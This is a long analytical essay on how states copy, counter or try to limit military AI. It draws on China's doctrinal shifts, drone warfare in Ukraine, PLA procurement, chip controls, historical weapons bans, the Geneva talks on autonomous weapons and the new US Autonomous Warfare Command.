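Part of the change began before the Gulf War. In December 1988, China stopped preparing mainly for a total war and turned to smaller, local ones. That strategy did not specify how to fight such wars or with what forces. China drew those answers from the Gulf War, so American influence explains only part of the change in the 1993 document.

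The delay until 1993 had domestic causes. The killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 had split the party leadership, and officers could not change the strategy until the leaders settled their differences in late 1992. Domestic turmoil had also delayed an earlier change. Dizikes's *The (evolving) art of war* reports that the Soviet Union massed troops on China's border in 1969, but the Cultural Revolution kept China from putting a new strategy into effect until 1980. Fravel therefore argues that China makes major changes when warfare has visibly shifted and the party is united. His argument rests on only three major changes, and officers' memoirs may exaggerate how much these were a reasoned response to a foreign war. But the order of events fits his account well.

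China, too, did more than copy the Americans. It emulated their joint operations and high-tech weapons, but its planners also kept the old principle of using inferior equipment to defeat a better-equipped enemy, and called for "assassin's maces", advanced weapons for subduing a stronger opponent. Fravel cites the 1999 Kosovo war as an example of how planners can draw both lessons from one war. It demonstrated stealth and precision bombing, but it also suggested that an army could blunt much of their effect by camouflaging its tanks, which may be the more useful lesson for a country that expects to be bombed.

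### Why copying can be slow or fail

Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity explains part of the delay. He argues that an innovation's spread depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. An aircraft carrier is hard to copy on both counts. Software for choosing targets is cheaper, but it works well only if rival services share their data and commanders let junior staff act on the results. Horowitz applied this research to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). According to the summary in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), he argues that AI could favour first movers and states that can integrate it on a large scale.

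The complexity of modern weapons also makes it harder to catch up. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli conclude that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They compare two attempts to copy the leading weapon of the day. Britain put HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with an unusual number of big guns, into service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship by 1909. China has had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite spies, hackers and global supply chains. Its first J-20s entered service about 12 years after the first American F-22 squadron, and in 2019 Gilli and Gilli still judged the Chinese aircraft inferior.

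This argument applies only partly to AI. An army can download a good language model in an afternoon, but connecting it to radars, satellites and missile batteries that different firms built in different decades is much more like building a stealth fighter. A rival could therefore match the model inside Maven quickly but take years to match the whole system.

Russia's record suggests that a state may need to see its own army perform badly before it copies a rival's. Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, asks why Russian military reforms achieved little in 1992, 1997 and 2003 but went much further from 2008. He expects a state to emulate a rival when it faces a serious threat and can extract the necessary money and people from its society. In the 1990s Russia's army did disastrously in Chechnya, but the state was too weak to carry out a large reform, and its nuclear weapons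 made one seem less urgent. He finds that reform required three conditions together: a possible threat to the nuclear balance, a state strong enough to pay for change, and an event that proved the old army ineffective. The 2008 reform followed the war with Georgia, which Russia won but fought clumsily.

Dall'Agnol's three failures and one success can fit many theories, and the success looks doubtful after Russia's failed attempt to take Kyiv, which its troops gave up weeks before his article appeared in May 2022. Even so, his condition of proven ineffectiveness is a useful warning about the Iran war. A general who has only seen American software work on television has a weaker case for major change than one whose own columns have been destroyed.

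### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

By 2023, the Russian and Ukrainian armies were both flying large numbers of small radio-controlled drones. Each side then jammed the other's radio links, which required no drones. The jamming led to two further countermeasures, one of which used AI.

AI guidance lets a drone finish its attack after its link to the operator has failed. Russia's Lancet, a larger attack drone, was an early example. According to Kempkey and colleagues, it carries computing modules from the American company Nvidia to recognise targets in the final phase of flight, and a December 2023 investigation documented its foreign electronics. In 2024, Ukrainian firms began supplying modules that did a similar job on much cheaper drones.

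The other answer was to control drones through a thin optical fibre, without AI. The pilot steers and sees through the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian drones of this kind began to appear in the spring of 2024, and Ukraine was fielding its own by early 2025. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but a human pilot keeps control until impact.

| Development | Who had it first | The other side's match | Approximate delay |
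|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled attack drones in large numbers | Ukraine, early 2023 | Russia, late 2023 | Half a year or more |
| AI guidance in the final approach | Russia (Lancet), by late 2023 | Ukraine (cheap drones), 2024 | Up to a year |
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, spring 2024 | Ukraine, early 2025 | Just under a year |

These dates are rough, because both armies try things out before outsiders notice, and having a few prototypes does not mean an army has caught up. Still, delays of less than a year are much shorter than the eight years China took to rewrite its doctrine. The two armies copy small, cheap devices that they can pick up from the battlefield and take apart, and soldiers die with every month of delay. China is studying an American command system from a distance, so it cannot take the system apart, and its soldiers are not dying while it catches up.

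Only some of these steps were imitation. Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drone after seeing it work, but both sides had reason to want AI guidance once jamming cut their own video links, whether or not the enemy used it. Two armies can therefore end up with similar machines because they face the same problem. Counting only AI drones would suggest a race in autonomy and overlook the fibre-optic drone, a popular way to avoid jamming without AI.

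AI guidance can help a great deal where jamming is heavy. An army needs six or seven ordinary drones for each hit but only one or two guided ones, based on the midpoints of the ranges CSIS gives for their success rates. Even with the least favourable figures, 70 against 20 per cent, the guidance module would be worth buying at up to two and a half times the price of the drone. However, officials and manufacturers supplied these rates, and the software can fail, as it did when the Lancet swerved into a pile of debris. The advantage would also be smaller wherever the radio link still worked.

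AI also helps find targets in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues cite a Ukrainian deputy defence minister as saying that the Avengers system, which scans drone video, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. That is roughly 1,700 a day, compared with the 1,000 or so that Maven reportedly generated on the first day against Iran, but the two numbers measure different work. Avengers may flag the same truck repeatedly, and spotting a truck in a video is a much smaller task than matching a weapon to a target and planning the strike.

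The low price of drones has mattered at least as much as their intelligence. Small drones and constant surveillance inflict such heavy losses on massed armoured attacks that Russia and Ukraine can each offset the other's tanks without building more of their own. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 assessment by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, that AI may favour "affordable mass" and the industrial powers that can produce it. If that is right, the shift could benefit China, which supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

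### Does a testing ground make a larger war likelier?

In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues challenge the habit of studying AI and war only as a matter between great powers. They argue that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI, which in turn feeds competition between the great powers and makes war between them more likely. They consider the effect on military AI close to certain and the effect on the great powers plausible but unproven.

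The war in Ukraine has cut development times from years to months, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange battlefield lessons, parts and designs. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Lessons from the use of Iranian Shahed drones over Ukraine have gone into systems that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Armed forces elsewhere have moved money into autonomous systems and defences against drones.

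Most of these examples show drones spreading, and not all drones contain AI. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch. Discussing terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill, but not knowledge of AI, has so far passed from conflict zones to armed groups. There is a strong case that AI has developed rapidly inside Ukraine, but the case that it has already spread far beyond Ukraine is somewhat weaker than "close to certain" suggests.

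For the second step, the paper models the chance of a great-power war as the rate of crises between great powers, times the share of those crises that become wars, times a multiplier for the effect of smaller wars, where 1 means no effect. To use invented numbers, if there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious crisis each year and one crisis in 50 leads to war, the annual risk is 0.2 per cent with a multiplier of 1, 0.22 per cent with a multiplier of 1.1, and 0.4 per cent with a multiplier of 2. The paper judges it "somewhat likely" that AI testing in smaller wars will push the multiplier up as the technology advances, but it does not estimate how far, so either increase would be consistent with that judgement.

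Military AI could raise the risk of war. Leaders who believe it favours the attacker may fear waiting, and faster systems leave less time to think in a crisis. Arms races are also more dangerous between established rivals, such as the United States and China. However, Ukraine's drones have arguably helped defenders more than attackers, which should make war less tempting. The paper also gives weight to Scharre's objection to the term "arms race", and acknowledges that much of the spending on autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war. This matters because countries that are modernising independently can look as if they are reacting to each other.

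### What the Chinese military has been trying to buy

Chinese military writers call the use of AI "intelligentization". They see it as the stage after mechanisation and "informatization", the networking of forces, which China made central to its strategy in 2004 after the wars in Kosovo and Iraq. The aim is to paralyse an enemy by finding and striking weak points in the systems that hold its forces together, such as sensors and communications. China's national AI plan of 2017 called for AI to support military command, a few months after Project Maven began.

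*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public procurement requests related to AI that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for decision-support systems, software to combine data from different sensors, and tools to generate and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for quick translation of Ukrainian documents, which suggests that somebody in the PLA was following the war in Ukraine closely.

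Many of the requests were for countermeasures. The PLA wanted AI to detect submarines from underwater sound, improve torpedo homing, track ships across the ocean and calculate satellite orbits. The United States has long been ahead under the sea and in space, so China would be using AI to counter American strengths that have little to do with AI. Decision-support software looks more like emulation, since Maven does similar work. But the PLA also has a domestic reason to want it, because its leaders do not fully trust their officers' judgment.

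Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, so the emphasis on American advantages is their impression from reading them. The public notices leave out secret programmes and do not show whether anything worked or entered service. Most of the projects were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Experiments are still a sign of intent, and short deadlines let an army find out what fails before spending much on it.

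Chinese companies seem willing to supply AI to the military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier study from CSET, the same Georgetown University centre, found that close to three quarters of 338 suppliers of AI to the PLA reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, though the traditional state suppliers remained the biggest. Nothing in these records resembles the Google protest of 2018, but that is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since a list of winning bidders would not include engineers who quit or firms that chose not to bid.

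There is also little sign that China matches its calls for limits with restraint. It publicly opposes the weaponisation of space, yet the PLA issued notices requesting algorithms to detect and track objects in orbit. Some of these algorithms may be for ordinary surveillance, as the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor picks up. Even if so, the notices contain no evidence that China gave up a programme for the sake of such limits.

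### Warnings from Washington in December

American officials now say China is moving faster than they expected. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) reports on a panel at the Reagan National Defense Forum in early December. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project to link sensors and weapons across the services. He said China had added AI to it over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined".

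Such a network matters most for hitting moving ships. A missile that flies 1,000 miles or more needs updates on the ship's position, and software can combine reports from satellites, aircraft and radar faster than people can. Rounds worried that this speed had brought the two countries closer to the point where a war could start quickly.

Rounds may be right, since members of his committees see classified intelligence. But the public cannot check his claim, and people who make such claims often have budgets to defend. Rounds helps to write the defence bills that pay for the American network. Horacio Rozanski, who told the same audience how much advanced Nvidia chips could do for weapon systems, runs Booz Allen, which sells AI to the Pentagon. In the procurement notices, the PLA was asking for ways to track ships at sea in 2023 and 2024. This supports the direction Rounds described but cannot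 confirm the change of pace that surprised him.

The timing also doesn't show what caused any speed-up. "The last year" covers the months before the Iran war as well as those after it, and China's interest in hitting ships at long range is much older. On 1 January 2024, a satellite photographed a full-size copy of an American aircraft carrier on a test range in a Chinese desert. Even if the network did speed up in 2026, engineers may have finished work they started years before.

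### Chips and distillation

China's ability to match the United States depends partly on its supply of advanced chips. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China, although in December 2025 the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 there under licence. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report that Beijing wants its AI laboratories to use fewer foreign chips. Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to running their models on more domestic chips, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on chips from Huawei. These steps do not show whether Chinese manufacturers can make enough chips, or good enough ones, to replace Nvidia's.

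Export controls on chips affect some military uses of AI much more than others. Training a leading language model takes an enormous data centre, while running a finished model, or training a small one to recognise ships, takes far less computing power. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that in May 2025 asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American rules bar from export to China. It wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. An army can get 16 chips through a middleman much more easily than 100,000.

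McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed chips in PLA notices from 2023 to 2026. They argue that export controls still matter because the PLA relies on models from civilian laboratories that need large numbers of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that security concerns would keep the Chinese military from relying on American chips, but his company profits from selling them. The notices are good evidence that some units want the chips, but they do not show how many the PLA received or how much it depends on them. Many other notices require Chinese technology.

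Chinese laboratories can also save computing power through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Engineers send a strong model many questions, collect its replies, and train a weaker model to give similar ones. They don't need to see the strong model's code, so a company that sells access to its model also gives rivals a way to imitate it. DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have reportedly distilled American models.

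Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, considers distillation a major reason why the American lead has shrunk. He cites a public leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. He also cites a Stanford experiment that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. This comparison overstates the saving, because the Stanford team started from Llama and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 excludes the cost of building either one. The leaderboard does not show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own research.

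Distillation is the cheapest form of emulation, but it requires a leading model to copy. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to get new models before the public does, so that it can use them while rivals have nothing to copy. That would help only if the armed forces could start using a model before its public release, and they have often been slow. Distillation also cannot supply data that the American model never had. A chatbot's answers contain no recordings of American submarines, so China still has to collect those itself before it can train software to recognise the submarines.

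### Which came first

A programme that started before an American success did not start because of it, though the success may have made it bigger or faster. Start dates are therefore better evidence of what prompted a programme than speeches by officials, who tend to credit or blame the other side.

| Programme or change | Date | American gain it might answer | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese strategy for local wars | December 1988 | Gulf War, 1991 | Began before, changed after |
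| Chinese strategy for high-tech wars | January 1993 | Gulf War, 1991 | After |
| Chinese requests for AI targeting and decision support | By 2023–24 | Iran war, 2026 | Before |
| AI guidance in Russia's Lancet | By late 2023 | Iran war, 2026 | Before |
| Chinese requests for DeepSeek models | By March 2025 | Iran war, 2026 | Before |
| Chinese drones and autonomous combat aircraft on parade | September 2025 | Iran war, 2026 | Before |
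| Faster AI-linked Chinese targeting network | Year to December 2026 | Iran war, 2026 | Overlaps |

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes autonomous aircraft among the main attractions of a parade in Beijing. Those aircraft must have been in development for years by then. The DeepSeek requests were probably a reaction to a civilian success in China. A PLA unit asked for a system that worked with the company's models in March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek had released the model that made it famous.

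Russia's AI guidance is the easiest case, because Ukrainian jamming and Russian losses explain it without any reference to American use of AI. China is harder. What it did before the Iran war could still have been a response to the United States, since Maven dates from 2017 and Chinese officers could read about it long before 2026. The requests about submarines and satellites are plainly a reaction to American power, but the United States has held that power for decades. In Richardson's terms, China does respond to its rival's arms, but mostly to arms other than AI.

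This limits what American backlash could achieve. If Congress or the technology companies forced the Pentagon to give up Maven, the submarines would still be in the Pacific, and the PLA would still want software to find them. Restraint in AI alone would end only China's copying of American AI and perhaps its rush to keep up.

The Iran war may yet change Chinese plans. China adopted a new military strategy two years after the Gulf War began, and the same delay would put a response to the Iran war in early 2028. Evidence could appear sooner in Chinese procurement notices. If requests for software that ranks targets and proposes weapons rose sharply after February 2026, while requests for submarine detection continued as before, that would suggest China was copying what the Americans did in Iran. A rise in requests for decoys, camouflage and ways to feed false data to an enemy's software would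 suggest that Chinese officers had decided to hide from and deceive such systems, as some proposed after watching the Kosovo war.

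## When visible weapons have led to limits, and the talks on autonomous weapons

States can respond to a rival's weapon by trying to limit it for everyone, rather than copying or countering it. They have done so several times after seeing a weapon's effects in war, so the visible use of AI could lead to restraint as well as imitation. The bans on poison gas, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions help show when restraint is likely.

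### Four bans

In 1899 Germany and other European powers agreed not to fire projectiles filled with poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops instead released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it. By 1918 both sides were using gas on a large scale. It killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly one per cent of the war's military dead, and masks soon made it less useful. In 1925 governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which banned using gas in war but not making or storing it. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate with gas.

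The threat of retaliation probably protected soldiers from gas more than the protocol did. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other on the battlefield. Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China and Iraq in its war with Iran all used gas against opponents who had little or none. The ban held best where both sides could punish a violation, much as cooperation can survive in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

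Governments banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them widely. By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind a soldier. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies gave up little, because they could keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily.

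Mines and cluster munitions had more military value, but they killed civilians long after the fighting ended. Countries in the CCW could not agree to ban either weapon, so supporters of the bans negotiated treaties outside the convention. The cluster munitions treaty came less than two years after Israel's 2006 bombardment left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. But the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the two decades after the 1997 ban, so the treaty may have influenced it anyway.

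| Weapon and year of ban | Military value | Who pushed for the ban | Checks on compliance | Record under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, 1925 | Modest once troops had masks | International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC); US delegates at the 1925 conference | None until a 1993 treaty added inspections | Held between Britain and Germany; broken in Ethiopia, China, Iran and Syria |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Small | ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Sweden | None | No hard test so far |
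| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Real, especially for guarding long borders with few troops | A coalition of campaign groups, ICRC, Canada | Mainly members' own yearly reports | Five withdrawals since 2025 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Considerable against troops spread over a wide area | A coalition of campaign groups, ICRC, Norway | Mainly members' own yearly reports | One withdrawal; Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used them |

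Russia's invasion of Ukraine severely tested the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that. The five countries that left were a small share of the treaty's more than 160 members, but they are all the NATO members that have a land border with Russia or Belarus, except Norway. A ban's total membership is thus a poor guide to whether the countries that feel most threatened will keep to it.

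In three of the four cases, the ban followed visible use. People had seen blinded soldiers and maimed children, not a side winning because of its new weapon. The comparable event in the Iran war is the bombing of the school at Minab, but it is an awkward basis for a campaign against AI because an outdated record and hurried staff contributed to the bombing along with the software.

Four cases chosen because they ended in bans cannot show how often visible weapons lead to limits. A church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, but armies kept using them. In 1899 governments banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years, and by 1915 aircraft and airships were bombing cities. Rules from the 1930s on submarine attacks against merchant ships collapsed in the Second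 World War. Adding these three failures makes bans look much less promising, even without counting tanks, radar and the many other weapons that nobody seriously tried to ban.

### Which kinds of military AI could states limit?

Scholars of arms control often say that limits are more likely when a weapon has little military value, harms people indiscriminately and belongs to a clear category, and when outsiders can check whether states comply. The four bans support the last condition least, since the one on blinding lasers has lasted for three decades without inspections. The 1899 gas agreement shows why a clear category matters, because it banned only projectiles and so left states free to release gas from cylinders.

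| Condition | AI targeting support | AI-guided drones | Fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | No: it saves a great deal of labour and time | No: guidance greatly raises hit rates under jamming | Unclear: few combat results, but a strong attraction where jamming is heavy |
| Indiscriminate harm | Depends on the data and on how well people check it | Usually not, since a person picks the target | Possibly, if the software mistakes civilians or their property for targets |
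| Clear category | No: the same platform also tracks supplies | Partly: final guidance shades into target selection | Partly: states have agreed on a definition, but borderline cases remain |
| Easy to verify | No | No | No |

Targeting support is the least promising candidate for a ban. It also attracts less stigma, because commanders can say it makes strikes more precise. In the strike experiment by Allison and colleagues, summarised in the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Americans preferred, by 23 percentage points, a strike with few deaths and a 65 per cent chance of success to one with many deaths and a 95 per cent chance. Greater effectiveness added a lot of support for weapons they considered legitimate but only a little for those they strongly opposed. A campaign against AI targeting would therefore do better to establish that it increases civilian deaths than to argue about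 its usefulness.

Fully autonomous weapons come closer to meeting the conditions, and a narrower ban might come closer still. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, have described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). A treaty limited to machines that target people would let armies keep autonomous defences against missiles, just as the laser ban let them keep range-finders. They would give up less, and the treaty's purpose would be easier to explain. But a drone that attacks trucks also kills the drivers, so negotiators would still have to argue about what counts as targeting a person.

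### How to inspect software

Verification is the hardest condition for any kind of military AI to meet. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that diplomats cannot solve this problem without AI researchers. Both work at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has a long record in nuclear monitoring, and their main comparison is with nuclear arms control.

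Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Two drones can be physically identical and differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval before attacking. Even if an inspector confirmed that a drone's software waited for approval, the army could install different software the next day.

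Fujimoto and Benz want rivals to agree on which parts of a military system inspectors may examine without learning its secrets. These could include its code, training data, logs and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They also propose safeguards against tampering and a way to monitor how much computing power each country uses for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this.

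That relationship seems doubtful for the weapons being discussed in Geneva. A limit on computing power, like export controls on chips, might constrain a large model that advises a headquarters but not the small guidance software on a cheap drone, which is closer to what people most want to ban.

Fujimoto and Benz discuss the main objection themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal inspection system after decades of talks, because many companies and governments do the relevant research, the knowledge has spread around the world, and most of it also has peaceful uses. Software is probably harder to inspect, since it is intangible and changes quickly. Inspections can also expose weaknesses. A navy that let a rival examine its target-recognition software might reveal which decoys fool the software.

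They reply that these obstacles make the work more urgent. Urgency is a good reason to fund research on verification, but it does not make a solution more likely. In the meantime, states could take confidence-building measures, which means sharing information and communicating regularly without agreeing to limits. The United States and China took a modest step of this kind in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

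Neither president could verify the other's promise, but each country has reasons to keep its own. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states may want even their adversaries to keep people in control, because the alternative is more dangerous for everyone. This reasoning works for nuclear launches, where a mistake would be disastrous for both sides, but much less well for drone strikes, where a mistake may mean hitting the wrong truck.

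### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They met informally from 2014, set up a formal expert group that first met in 2017, and adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019. A conference in 2021 failed to agree on treaty negotiations. The expert group continued its work, and on 5 September 2026 all 128 member states accepted a text that defines the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A review conference in November was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

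The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Russia used that power on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted an agenda. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, on the compromise that delegates reached after talking through the night. The delegates told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The text omits the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

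Delegates approved this on 21 November but put off deciding whether the result will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit because the experts now have a deadline for producing an instrument, but every state that could block a treaty in 2026 will still be able to block one in 2028.

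The United States and Russia both resist binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers the technology. Israel also opposed binding rules, and a Geneva foundation that funds work on the issue counts India among the main opponents of negotiations.

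China's position is harder to classify. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defines these weapons narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that kill indiscriminately, so a drone that its operator can recall would remain legal. China could accept a ban on these terms without giving up much that its armed forces are likely to want.

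Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives a similar figure, around 100. If the CCW stays blocked, these states could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the mine and cluster munitions bans did. They would probably get a stronger text that way, but the countries with the most advanced programmes would be free to ignore it.

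### What the talks leave out

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might have changed little about the American campaign in Iran. Maven and Israel's Lavender both fall outside the UN's definition of such weapons because people approve the targets the software proposes.

Targeting support fits better in a separate UN discussion of AI in the military domain. In 2025 the Netherlands proposed three days of informal exchanges on that subject in Geneva in 2026, and said it did not presume "a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against the proposed resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. American diplomats warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology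 under central control.

The most widely used forms of military AI therefore face the weakest international process. Governments can also back a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which few governments have, while they keep buying systems that generate targets much faster than people can check them.

### Did Gaza, Ukraine and Iran change how states vote?

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, so countries' positions can be compared as the wars went on. The first and third counts below come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the second comes from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

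| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |

The number of supporters fell in 2025 mainly because fewer states voted, and the share in favour hardly changed. In 2026, after the Iran war had begun, 163 states supported that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was seven more than in 2025 but one fewer than in 2023.

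These votes are a rough measure. The resolutions are not binding, their wording changes from year to year, and support was so high at the start that it had little room to grow. The votes also began too late for a true before-and-after comparison. By the first one, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had lasted 20 months and the war in Gaza more than three weeks, though most reporting on Israel's AI targeting systems there came later.

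Some countries changed their votes, in both directions. India voted against the resolution in 2023, according to Computer Weekly, and abstained in 2024. North Korea went from abstaining to voting against. China, Iran and Israel abstained both times, so neither the bombing of Gaza nor Israel's use of AI there changed their votes.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2023, but all six abstained when the full Assembly voted in December 2024. Within about a year, four of them had left or were leaving the mine treaty, and Ukraine had declared its obligations suspended. This suggests that countries close to the fighting became less willing to accept limits. But the 2024 resolution also set up talks in New York outside the CCW, and some of the six may have objected to the new forum.

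*Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States supported the 2023 resolution, but by 2025 it was opposing UN resolutions on military AI. A simpler explanation for this reversal is Donald Trump's return to office, which preceded it. The war with Iran began after the reversal, so it cannot have been the cause.

Support for negotiations may have grown more than the votes show. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the expert group's draft. In November 2026, the campaign counted 98 states open to negotiations. But signing a joint declaration is a bigger commitment than being open to negotiations, so the two figures do not prove that support more than doubled. The clearest calls for urgency came from Guterres, the UN human rights chief and the ICRC, who do not have armies of their own. Guterres and the ICRC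 had already asked in 2023 for a ban by 2026.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the Pentagon issued deadlines for a new military command for unmanned weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. By 4 December, the team setting up the command was to direct the armed services on creating robotics career fields.

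Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, before the Geneva decision, so it was not a response to that decision. It is better evidence of a demonstration effect. Hegseth calls drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and points to the casualties they have caused in Ukraine. He named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France later won the war.

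The command's approved mission is to build affordable "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, which include drones with human pilots. Many of these systems would probably have some autonomy, but the memo does not specify how much of an attack decision the Pentagon intends to leave to software. Despite its name, then, the command does not show that the United States has decided to field weapons that a treaty would ban.

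Congress must also pass a law to create the new combatant command. The planners are supposed to consult lawmakers by the end of December about its powers to buy equipment and to act in some ways like a separate armed service. According to the memo, if no law follows, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Lawmakers who want limits on autonomous weapons could write them into the bill, though they would have less leverage if Hegseth can set up much of the organisation without a law.

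If both timetables hold, the command will have been operating for 15 months when the Geneva experts' mandate expires at the end of 2028. Governments banned blinding lasers while the weapons were still mostly prototypes, but negotiators working on autonomous weapons may face an established command with its own budget, suppliers and career officers.
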